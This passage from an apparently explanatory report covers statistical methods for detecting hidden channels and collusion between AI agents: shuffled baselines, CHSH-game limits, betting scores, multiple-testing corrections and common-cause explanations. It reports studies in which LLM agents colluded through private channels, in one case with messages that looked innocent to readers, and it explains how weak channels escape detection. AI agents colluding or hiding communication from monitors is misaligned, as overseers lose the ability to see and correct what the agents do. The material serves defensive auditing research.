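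| Agents given no purpose, hexadecimal | 0.962 / 0.937 | 0.957 / 0.936 | 0.961 / 0.935 | 0.959 / 0.950 |
| Random number generator, decimal | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.981 / 0.994 | 0.981 / 0.994 |
| Random number generator, hexadecimal | 0.976 / 0.987 | 0.973 / 0.988 | 0.978 / 0.987 | 0.975 / 0.987 |

The numbers were clearly less random when the agents were trying to communicate, especially in decimal. Two other measures of entropy gave the same ordering. Repetition did not always add structure, since the entropy of the decimal messages rose in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

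Low entropy doesn't mean that anyone learned anything, however. In Harmony, 5 made up 65% of the decimal numbers sent in single-round games and 83% in ten-round games, and 5 is also the reward for mutual cooperation. If an agent always sends 5, its messages have zero entropy and its partner learns nothing from them. An encrypted message can look perfectly random and still carry a secret.

The effect on cooperation has to be measured separately, and it varied from game to game:

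- **Harmony.** In single rounds, cooperation was high under every condition. It dipped slightly in mixed and selfish pairs when the agents produced numbers. By the last of ten rounds, selfish pairs cooperated least when they had English or were using numbers to communicate.
- **Snowdrift.** Communication made no visible difference in single rounds, where the agents' personalities decided the outcome. In the last of ten rounds, there was clearly less cooperation with no messages, English, decimal communication or purposeless numbers than under the other conditions.
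- **Stag Hunt.** In single rounds, mixed pairs cooperated less with English or decimal communication, and somewhat less with hexadecimal communication. After ten rounds they cooperated most with English. No channel consistently helped selfish pairs.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** In single rounds, English and decimal communication reduced cooperation in mixed pairs. English raised it in selfish pairs, but numbers did not. After ten rounds, English led to more cooperation in both types of pair.

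Cooperative pairs always cooperated fully in the last of ten rounds. The other pairs generally cooperated less at the end of a long game than in a single round.

The most structured signals therefore didn't coincide with the best results. Decimal communication had the lowest entropy in every game, yet cooperation was lower with it in two of them and it produced no clear gain in any. An auditor who finds a pattern in agents' messages still has to show that it affected what they did, and an unusually good result likewise needs evidence that messages caused it.

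The Snowdrift results also show why silence can be a poor baseline. Agents that received numbers from a random number generator, which can't carry information from one agent to the other, cooperated more in the last round than agents that received nothing. So did agents communicating in hexadecimal. An auditor who compared the hexadecimal group only with silent agents might have attributed its gain to communication, even though random numbers also produced a gain.

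Buscemi and colleagues also measured how closely cooperation under each condition followed the round-by-round pattern seen with English, leaving out the cooperative pairs. The correlation was 0.486 for decimal communication and 0.381 for hexadecimal. With no messages it was 0.435, so most of the resemblance came from the games themselves. The difference between 0.486 and 0.435 is small for series of only ten rounds.

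### Pairing agents with strangers

Agents can be tested in isolation to measure how well they do without contact. They can also be re-paired to see whether they do better with their usual partner than with another agent. Re-pairing is helpful when two agents agree partly because they are copies of the same model, since a new partner copied from that model has the same training. If the usual pair scores no better than the new pairs, their shared training may be enough to explain the result.

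The agents used for the baseline must be unable to communicate with each other, but they must face the same task. Take again the two software reviewers that agree on 90% of the files, and suppose that each approves 90% of them. If an auditor shuffles one reviewer's verdicts among the files, the two sets of verdicts will agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The eight-point gap is not evidence of a channel, because shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from judging the same file. A fairer baseline compares the first reviewer's verdicts with those of a copy of the second that reviewed the same files in a separate session.

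The strangers should also be as similar as possible to the original partners. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayler and colleagues (2026) in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. If an auditor splits up two copies of a model and pairs each with a different model, the score may therefore fall even if the copies never communicated. Long-standing partners may also have learned each other's habits through permitted work, which a newcomer would not know.

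Re-pairing can miss a channel too. If every copy of a model hides information in the same way, any two copies can read each other's hidden messages, and newly paired copies will do just as well as the original pair. The auditor can avoid this by combining recorded actions from separate sessions, because nothing said in one session could have reached the other. But recorded actions can't respond to a partner's moves, so in a negotiation or any other task with turns, the combined pair may do badly for that reason alone.

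A shuffled baseline can also be miscalculated. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) describes an example from a real incident in which thousands of agents used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza wanted to know whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. He planned to count such pairs of edits, then shuffle the agents' names among the edits many times, counting again after each shuffle.

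The first analysis used a test that would have found coordination in any data, so its p-value of about 0.0005 was not evidence of coordination. The software had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, which left 2,286,667 pairs, all from different agents. That is the highest count possible. Shuffling the agents' names inevitably gave some pairs the same name twice, so the shuffled counts were lower.

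Murtuza then selected the pairs without looking at the names. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) came from different agents. This share was significantly lower than in the shuffled data, mainly because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page. Yet the agents were communicating, since 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total, contained the language they used to relay information to each other. The corrected baseline was valid for the question it tested, but the timing of edits was a poor measure of communication.

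General pages that nearly every visitor edited, such as the wiki's front page, would have dominated the result. Adding eight of them increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. An auditor could account for these pages' popularity in the baseline by shuffling names only within each page, which keeps busy pages busy and changes only who edited them.

### Comparing a team with a known best result

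For some tasks, a computer can find the best possible result from a full description of the task, even if nobody can calculate how close separate agents could get to it. An auditor can then measure how far a team falls short of that result and who bears the loss. *Colosseum*, the test suite by Nakamura and colleagues, does this with distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the choices and a formula gives the total reward for every combination.

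In the main task, six agents act as engineers dividing up tickets in a software project. Each has private skills and limited hours. The agents discuss the tickets, then each claims at most one. The formula adds points for the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and subtracts points for the work involved and for duplicate claims. Other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

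Let x be the combination of actions that the agents chose, F(x) the total reward, and x* the best combination. The team's regret is F(x*) − F(x). An individual agent's regret is

δ_i(x) = max over a of r_i(a, x₋ᵢ) − r_i(x),

where r_i is the part of the reward credited to agent i, x₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and a runs over the actions that agent i could have taken. It is the extra reward the agent could have had by acting differently while everyone else did the same.

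Now take a group S that may be colluding. Its coalition advantage is

(average δ_i of agents outside S) − (average δ_i of agents in S).

If the two suspected agents have regrets of 1 and 2, and the other four have regrets of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the coalition advantage is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. On average, the suspects came closer than the others to the best each could have achieved.

These measures can wrongly suggest collusion, since agents that are bad at the task can have high regret, and a capable pair can have an advantage without any secret agreement. The auditor must know which agents to treat as the coalition. Individual regret can also miss harm because it holds everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose a coalition talks an outsider out of a good ticket and then claims it. If the penalty for a duplicate claim exceeds the ticket's value, the loss adds nothing to the outsider's regret. When nobody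 can find the true optimum, Nakamura and colleagues instead use the result of ordinary operation without collusion, which brings back the problems of a measured baseline.

In the experiment's main test, the researchers ran each problem twice, once with only a public message board and once with an added private board for two randomly chosen agents. The instructions were otherwise identical and did not suggest colluding. The public-only run served as the baseline for the run with the private board. A language-model judge scored each conversation for collusion from 0 to 5.

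Across 19 models, with ten paired problems each, the private channel raised the average collusion score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. For comparison, a pair of GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude reached an average advantage of 3.80. Their advantage fell to 0.42 when a monitor read their private messages and used the public board to report any plotting.

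GPT-4.1 mini showed a different pattern. In 50 paired problems, the private channel increased its coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the collusion score rose by only 0.13 out of 5. An auditor who only read the messages would have seen almost no sign of the change. The evidence is weak because the interval barely excludes zero and the researchers picked this model because it had stood out in the first ten problems. If the 50 problems include those ten, the estimate exaggerates the effect. Nakamura and colleagues call the result exploratory.

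Kimi K2 Instruct agents that were told to collude did so in their conversations but not in their actions. They gained no significant advantage even when the researchers let them choose first, although better actions were available. Across the 19 models, those whose conversations became more suspicious didn't tend to gain more advantage (the correlation was −0.24, not significantly different from zero). Errors by the language model that judged the conversations probably don't fully explain this. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as one of the three agreed with the other two.

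Even a clear gain from the private channel would not show that secrecy caused it, because an extra board also lets the two agents exchange more messages, which may help them avoid duplicate claims legitimately. In one private exchange, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid overlapping. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra messages, an auditor could give the same two agents an extra board that everyone can read.

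### Scoring who benefits from whose actions

An auditor who knows neither the limit nor the colluders can also look for pairs of agents that consistently help each other. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes such a method for poker. Winnings alone are weak evidence of collusion in poker, because luck strongly affects them and most successful players are honest.

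The method starts with an estimate of how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. Each bet or fold changes these estimates. The effect of player k on player j is the sum of the changes in j's estimate caused by k's moves:

C(j,k) = Σ [V_j(after the move) − V_j(before the move)],

where V_j is the estimate for player j and the sum runs over all of k's moves. The results form what Mazrooei and colleagues call a collusion table. The one below is their example, with one entry corrected so that each column adds up to zero, as it must when one player's gain is another's loss.

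| Effect on | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 |

A and B both lost money in this hand because the cards favoured C, but their moves helped each other. The total impact score adds up the effects of a pair's moves on both its members. For A and B it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures how much more each player's moves helped the other than they helped everyone else. A's moves were worth 13 more to B than to C, and B's moves were worth 20 more to A than to C, so the score is 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

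Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with known colluders, so they built 14 computer players, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. The types included two partners who colluded whenever they met, honest players, and players who treated everyone as a colluder. "Accidental colluders" always helped whoever sat on a particular side of them. The real colluders maximised their own winnings plus 0.9 times their partner's. Every possible group of three played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas Hold'em.

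Two of the 91 possible pairs were colluding, one strong and one weak. The researchers tested two methods of estimating expected winnings. Total impact ranked the colluding pairs first and second with the first method, and first and fourth with the second. Marginal impact ranked them second and third with both methods, behind a pair of accidental colluders. When the researchers used the second method with only 100,000 hands per group, total impact again ranked the colluding pairs first and fourth, and marginal impact ranked them first and third. The weak colluders lost money overall, so an investigator who looked only at the biggest winners would have missed them.

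The method's main weakness is that no score based on benefit could clear the accidental colluders, because their play did benefit certain opponents. Mazrooei and colleagues present the scores as a way to decide whom to investigate first and do not claim that a high score proves collusion. The test was also fairly easy, since only two pairs colluded and both used the kind of strategy the scores are designed to detect. Outside games with fixed rules, an auditor would need another way to estimate what each agent could expect to gain, and errors in that estimate could make an innocent pair appear to be helping each other.

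A high score is also not evidence of a hidden channel, because the colluding players never saw each other's cards. They only followed strategies that valued a partner's winnings, and they could have agreed on those strategies before the first hand. A player who secretly learned another's cards and used that knowledge only for its own benefit would have a hidden channel, but might not stand out as one of a pair who help each other.

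Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for dependence between agents' actions instead of mutual benefit. They use mutual information, the number of bits that one agent's action reveals about another's. They report that it detects different degrees of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, and they extend the method to poker. The method doesn't require estimating winnings, but it can't distinguish a message from a plan made earlier. For example, two Rock Paper Scissors players who follow the same random list of moves share 1.58 bits per round, the maximum possible, without communicating during the game.

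## Testing whether the excess could be chance

A pair of agents that wins 800 of 1,000 rounds of the CHSH game scores 80%, above the no-communication limit of 75%. The excess of five percentage points could come from a hidden channel or from luck. To judge whether luck is plausible, an auditor calculates how often agents without a channel would win at least 800 rounds.

### Setting up the test

The auditor makes four decisions before seeing any results:

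1. The null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to refute. Here it is that nothing passes between the agents during a round, so their chance of winning is at most the limit, L.
2. The statistic. Here it is the number of wins, c, counting errors and time-outs as losses.
3. The number of rounds, n.
4. The threshold, α, which is the highest false-positive rate the auditor will accept. Here it is 0.001.

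The p-value is the probability of at least c wins for agents that have no channel and play as well as possible:

p = Σ_{i=c}^{n} (n choose i) · L^i · (1−L)^(n−i).

For 800 wins in 1,000 rounds and a limit of 75%, p is about 0.0001. Agents playing as well as possible without a channel would win at least 800 rounds by chance in about one of every 9,000 such tests, and agents playing worse would do so less often. Since p is below the threshold, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The probability that a channel exists also depends on how common channels are, so this result doesn't make a channel 99.99% certain.

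Making the decisions in advance matters because almost any data will contain something surprising. Elkouss and Wehner (2015), in *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities*, a paper about physics experiments that test limits like the one in the CHSH game, warn against running a few more trials when the p-value isn't yet low enough. Choosing the statistic after seeing the data also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tries twenty unrelated statistics, each with a threshold of 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Running the finished analysis on simulated data that contain no channel is also worthwhile, and would have exposed the error in Murtuza's first analysis of the wiki edits.

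### Agents that remember earlier rounds

The formula treats the rounds as independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. But language-model agents remember earlier rounds, change tactics after a loss, and may learn each other's habits, so one round can affect the next. *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole* raised the same concern about physics experiments, where a device's result could depend on everything it had measured before.

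In *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, Gill imagines an opponent who thinks he can beat the limit and programs two networked computers to play the game. Between rounds, the computers may send each other anything, and the opponent may rewrite their programs. Gill requires only that each computer receives a fresh coin toss in every round, and that neither receives the other's toss until both have answered.

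Suppose we freeze both computers just before the coin tosses arrive. Each computer's answer to each possible input is then fixed, so the pair plays one of the sixteen fixed strategies and wins on at most three of the four input pairs. The coin tosses pick the input pair, so the chance of winning this round is at most 75%, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Gill compares the opponent to a roulette player, who can vary the stakes by any system but faces unfavourable odds on every spin. The player's money is a supermartingale, a running total whose next change is never positive on average, whatever its past. Gill used supermartingale theory to prove that the chance of a large excess shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Gill (2021), in *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"*, recalls that he wanted to bet safely against Luigi Accardi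 that no such programs could beat the limit.

Elkouss and Wehner sharpened this result and proved that the binomial formula above holds for agents with any amount of memory. To see why, we can think of each round as being settled by a random number between 0 and 1, with the agents winning if it falls below their current chance of winning. Their history can change that chance but never raise it above 0.75, so they can't win a round in which the number is higher than that. Their wins therefore can't exceed the number of rounds in which the random number is below 0.75, and the binomial formula describes how many of those rounds there will be.

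The test can't detect agents that secretly exchange notes between rounds because, by the same argument, the notes gain them nothing in this game. The result applies only to rounds that agents either win or lose. When a round can earn several scores, memory can help the agents, and the bound that Elkouss and Wehner prove for such games is larger by a factor of about 2.7.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, used this kind of test in Delft. Electrons in two laboratories 1.3 km apart stood in for the agents. Each laboratory generated a random bit and recorded an answer before a signal travelling at the speed of light could have carried the other's bit to it. The researchers completed 245 rounds in 220 hours, and 196 were wins, which gave a p of 0.039. A conventional analysis, which assumed independent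 rounds and perfectly random bits, gave 0.019. The win rate was 80%, the same as in the example above, but p was more than 300 times larger because there were fewer rounds.

Because the distance had excluded messages, the physicists took the excess as evidence against theories in which the particles follow a plan they carry with them. An auditor of ordinary software can instead exclude entangled particles, which leaves a message between the agents as the explanation for the excess.

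The random inputs can have patterns, provided they are independent of whatever produces the answers. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, took theirs from about 100,000 people typing zeros and ones in a video game. The players chose 0 about 52% of the time and switched digits too often, yet the bits were good enough for thirteen experiments. But agents with a memory could exploit such habits. Elkouss and Wehner show that if each input bit can be guessed with probability at most 0.5 + τ, the limit for the CHSH game rises to 0.75 + τ − τ². With bits that come up 0 in 51% of rounds, the limit is 75.99%, and the p-value for 800 wins rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.0014, which is above the threshold of 0.001.

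### Checking the results as they come in

An auditor who monitors agents in operation won't want to wait until round 1,000 to check the p-value, but checking it repeatedly makes it more likely to fall below the threshold by chance. With a threshold of 2.5%, ten evenly spaced checks produce a false alarm for nearly 10% of pairs that have no channel and play at the limit. If the auditor never stops checking, a false alarm is eventually certain. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", a phrase Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues quote in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

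A betting score avoids the problem. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets, round after round, that the agents win 80% of the time. A win multiplies the score by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.067, and a loss multiplies it by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. If the agents really win 75% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.75 × (0.80/0.75) + 0.25 × (0.20/0.25) = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain. If they win less often, the auditor expects to lose. As with the binomial test, this holds however much the agents remember.

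*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains the general theory. An e-value is the result of any bet that can't be expected to make money if the null hypothesis is true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis, the chance that a running score like this one ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α set to 0.001, the auditor can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 1,000. After 800 wins and 200 losses, the score is about 1,100.

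This is weaker evidence than the binomial test provides on the same data. A score of 1,100 corresponds to a false-alarm probability of about 0.0009, compared with 0.0001 for an auditor who committed to exactly 1,000 rounds. But the betting auditor can often stop sooner. If the agents really win 80% of rounds, the score reaches 1,000 after just under 1,000 rounds on average. A fixed-length test with the same false-alarm threshold needs about 1,370 rounds to have a 90% chance of detecting them.

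The win rate the auditor bets on has to be close to the agents' true rate. If the agents have a weak channel and win 77% of rounds, a bet on 80% steadily loses money, even though 77% is above the limit. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the initial stake equally among four win rates, which guarantees a total score at least a quarter of what the best of the four bets would have made with the whole stake. Because a poorly chosen bet can lose even when there is a channel, a low score isn't evidence that there is none. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bettor who never risks anything will finish with a score of 1 whatever the truth is.

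If each round is given a score s between 0 and 1 instead of a win or a loss, the auditor can multiply by 1 + λ(s − L), where λ sets the size of the bet and is at most 1/L. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses bets of this form to detect players who could have earned more by acting differently. The auditor may also change the test partway through. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values so that an auditor can choose the next case based on earlier results while still controlling false alarms.

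### How many rounds a weak channel takes to find

The number of rounds needed depends mostly on the size of the excess. If the agents' true win rate is q, the auditor needs about

n = [z_α · √(L(1−L)) + z_β · √(q(1−q))]² / (q − L)²

rounds. For a threshold of 0.001 and a 90% chance of detection, z_α is 3.09 and z_β is 1.28. The table applies this to a planted secret with four equally likely values, for which the limit is 25%.

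| True success rate | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63 |
| 40% | 170 |
| 35% | 380 |
| 30% | 1,500 |
| 26% | 36,000 |

Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. The same rule applies to betting scores. When Gauthier and colleagues tested their method on simulated football players who departed slightly from an agreed strategy, the detection time grew as one over the square of the departure.

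A success rate of 30% could come from a channel that passes on as little as 0.01 bits per round, which would be useless for most purposes. It could also come from agents that share the whole secret in one round out of fifteen and guess in the rest, and in some settings one leak in fifteen is serious. The auditor can detect such leaks faster by planting a secret that is harder to guess. With 100 possible values, the limit is 1%, and these agents would succeed 7.6% of the time. The auditor then needs about 140 rounds instead of 1,500. This only works if the channel can carry the longer secret, which takes 6.6 bits instead of 2.

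### Testing many pairs

Fifty agents make 1,225 pairs. If an auditor tests every pair at a significance threshold of 0.01 and no pair has a hidden channel, the tests will still flag about 12 pairs by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes about 0.000008, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among all the pairs to at most 1%. The correction moderately increases the amount of data needed. To distinguish a 30% success rate from 25% with a 90% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 2,400 rounds per pair instead of 1,000. With betting scores, the correction multiplies the alarm level by the number of pairs, raising it from 100 to 122,500.

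An auditor who can investigate several pairs may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Gauthier and colleagues use e-BH, in which the auditor ranks the m scores from highest to lowest, finds the largest k for which the k-th score is at least m/(kα), and flags the top k pairs. With 1,225 pairs and a false discovery rate α of 10%, a single outstanding pair needs a score of 12,250. If ten pairs stand out, each needs only 1,225. The auditor must read all the scores at the same moment, because reading each pair's score at its own best moment could break the guarantee.

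Neither correction requires the pairs to be independent, which matters because each agent belongs to 49 pairs and one unusual agent can affect all 49.

### Comparing the data with shuffled data

The binomial test requires a known limit, but the success rate measured in isolated runs is only an estimate. Suppose again that a team succeeds in 55% of ordinary runs and 40% of isolated ones, with 100 runs of each kind. Treating 40% as the exact limit gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is far too low because the calculation leaves out chance variation in the isolated runs.

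A permutation test accounts for that luck. The auditor pools all 200 results, randomly relabels 100 as ordinary and the rest as isolated, and calculates the difference in successes between the two groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the difference tends to be when the labels mean nothing. A difference of 15 or more appears in about 2% of the shuffles, so p is about 0.02, ten times the earlier figure.

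The shuffling must break only the link under test. If the agents worked on easy tasks in the morning and hard ones in the afternoon, the auditor should shuffle labels only among tasks of similar difficulty. If two trading agents are both more active in busy hours, moving one agent's trades to random times of day would remove this shared pattern and make the real data look suspicious even if the agents never communicated. Shuffling within each hour preserves the pattern. When an agent's actions come in long runs, the auditor can keep the runs intact by shifting the agent's whole record forward or back in time.

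When the auditor has planted secrets drawn at random, it is easy to test whether the excess could be chance. The auditor draws new sets of secrets in the same way and counts how often the agents' recorded answers match a new set at least as well as they match the planted one. This test requires no assumptions about the agents.

Ghanem proposes shuffling the agents' identities and measuring how many standard deviations the real data lie from the shuffled average. This works if the agents would be interchangeable without a channel. If one agent is more capable or has a different role, the shuffled data will differ from the real data even without a channel.

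The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. The usual formula counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001. To reach the corrected threshold for 1,225 pairs, the auditor would need at least 122,499 shuffles per pair.

### Setting a threshold from control episodes

For some measures, such as odd timing in an agent's queries, nobody can calculate how innocent agents would score, and shuffling may not reproduce their behaviour. Ghanem instead measures innocent agents' scores on control episodes, runs in which the agents have no incentive to collude. A program computes a single suspicion score from several signals, including the timing of messages, the pattern of tool calls, unusual wording, and the statistical dependence between what agents write and how the task turns out. The threshold is the score that only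 a fraction α of the control episodes exceed.

There is no evidence yet on how well this works. Ghanem labels the numbers in the paper's tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced once the experiments have been run. These placeholders show near-perfect detection of known codes and worse results against agents that keep changing their code.

The calibration step is statistically sound, but it takes a lot of data. With 100 control episodes, the strictest possible threshold is the highest control score, and a new episode without hidden communication has about a 1% chance of exceeding it. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 control episodes. The control episodes must also resemble the suspected ones, and some may contain unintended channels. If they do, the threshold will be too high and the auditor will miss similar channels later.

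Betting scores give a weaker guarantee when they rely on control data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that if the odds are estimated from a calibration sample, the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the choice of sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related restriction on its continuous monitoring method, whose guarantee covers a single agent on independently drawn tasks and fails if the agent is updated. A planted secret doesn't have this weakness, since its limit holds for any agent.

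Ghanem also derives an upper limit on the share of colluding episodes a detector can catch if it uses only the agents' traces, meaning their messages, tool calls and timing. The limit is α + √(ε/2), where ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding traces, measured with natural logarithms. If ε is 0.005 and α is 0.001, no such detector can catch more than 5.1% of colluding episodes. An auditor who has planted a secret may do better, because they can also compare the traces with the secret.

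### When the limit is wrong

Every p-value in the binomial test depends on the limit assumed for agents without a channel. Suppose an auditor uses 75% but has overlooked something that lets such agents win 80% of the time. Collecting more data then makes the false conclusion that they communicated look more certain. If they win at that rate, p is about 0.0001 after 1,000 rounds and about 10⁻³² after 10,000.

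*A Preparation Nonstationarity Loophole in Superconducting-Qubit Bell Tests* (Pal, Karoliya and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen in the CHSH game, using quantum processors whose settings drift slowly over time. If experimenters run the four input pairs in separate blocks, the processor's condition differs slightly for each pair, which raises the limit. Expressed as a win rate, the new limit is 0.75 + 0.75δ, where δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the conditions differ between blocks. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 78.75%, and 800 wins in 1,000 rounds would be unremarkable (p-value about 0.18).

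Language-model agents could benefit in the same way if their prompts or notes changed between blocks. Suppose they have four plans, each of which loses on a different input pair. If in every block they happen to use only the three plans that win on that block's pair, they will win every round without communicating. Here δ is one third, and the limit is 100%. The auditor can prevent this by drawing a new input pair at random for every round, but can't tell from the p-value that this is necessary.

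## Ruling out coordination that needs no channel

A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the agents' success, but it doesn't identify the cause. Two agents can do better than expected because they had the same training, read the same data, or each chose what the other would find obvious. They may also be using permitted signals, reacting to the same public feedback, or getting better at the task. Sometimes the score is wrong. Each of these explanations predicts something that a hidden channel doesn't, so an auditor can test each one.

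### Shared training and prompts

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the reasoning about common causes in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. In one of his examples, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, two lamps in a room go out at the same moment. Both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out by coincidence, so we look for a blown fuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the general statement. Suppose that events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(A and B) > P(A) · P(B), and that neither causes the other. Then they have a common cause C, and once we know whether C occurred, A and B are independent:

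P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) · P(B|C),

with the same equation for cases where C did not occur. C also makes each event more likely. Together these conditions give

P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B) = P(C) · P(not C) · [P(A|C) − P(A|not C)] · [P(B|C) − P(B|not C)].

Every factor on the right is positive, so a common cause is enough to produce the correlation. If two agents' actions are correlated, either one agent influenced the other or something else influenced both, and only the first case requires a channel.

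According to an older entry in the same encyclopedia, the principle doesn't seem to hold universally. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a supplement to its entry on probabilistic causation, adds that a factor can satisfy the equations without being a common cause. A hidden message can satisfy them too. If one agent leaves a note in a shared folder and the other acts on it, their actions may be independent once we know what the note says. An auditor therefore also has to show that the supposed common cause came before the information that the agents were meant to keep separate.

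Suppose two copies of a model each name a number from 1 to 10, and each says 7 with probability 0.8. Both say 7 in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs. Matches on other numbers add between 0.4 and 4 percentage points, depending on how the remaining answers are spread. An auditor who assumed all ten numbers were equally likely would expect matches in only 10% of runs and would take 64% as overwhelming evidence of communication.

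Shuffling the runs exposes this mistake. The auditor pairs the first copy's answer from one run with the second copy's answer from another, such as run 12 with run 30, and recalculates the match rate. If the copies only share a preference for 7, the rate stays at about 64%. If the rate falls, something that varies between runs must be linking the copies. That could be a channel or the prompt. Suppose half the prompts lead both copies to say 7 and the other half lead both to say 3. The copies then match every time, but the shuffled answers match only half the time. Shuffling only among runs with the same prompt removes this difference.

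Real models behave much like the example. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that most models use only two or three of the values when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that 7 is the most common choice of models trained to follow instructions. It was also the most common choice among 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9, 28.4% of whom chose it.

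Models from different companies also agree. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of replies, and when the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare. For example, only 31% of people named oak first. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could.

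Models can match on an unusual answer without communicating, because those that avoid the most common answer often share a second choice: 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Related models also shared particular rare answers more often than expected from their general habits.

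Parikh found a possible source for one of these habits. Before fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After training on example replies, it did so in 27 of 198. In those examples, "serendipity" was the word that a simulated random-word tool returned most often. This shows how a detail of the training data could make separate copies agree, though it doesn't prove that the tool caused the habit.

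### Shared mistakes

When two language models give the same wrong answer, this is weak evidence that they communicated, because models often make the same mistakes without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions, using records from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

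Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. An auditor who finds that two reviewers missed the same bug should therefore compare them with other models that reviewed the same code separately.

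*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a specialised subject. Four models answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems. After a correction for how common each feature was, the models' false-positive rates had an average pairwise correlation of 0.91.

Agreement between models also seems to be increasing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared what models and human readers marked in texts, on a scale where zero means chance agreement. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, while two human readers scored about 0.04. The size of the gap depends on the method, since putting the models through the same procedure as the readers roughly halved it. Even so, an auditor who uses older models to measure innocent agreement may set the baseline too low for newer ones.

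Some measures also make answers look more alike than they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) converted longer answers into lists of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that answers to the same prompt score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. An auditor who measures similarity this way should compare suspected agents with separate agents that answered the same prompt.

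### Focal points

Agents can also match by working out what a partner is likely to choose. Thomas Schelling described this in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people to name heads or tails, and told them they would win if a partner they couldn't contact named the same. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Two people drawn at random from this group would match 75% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. When the task was to meet someone in New York with no agreed time or place, most people chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points.

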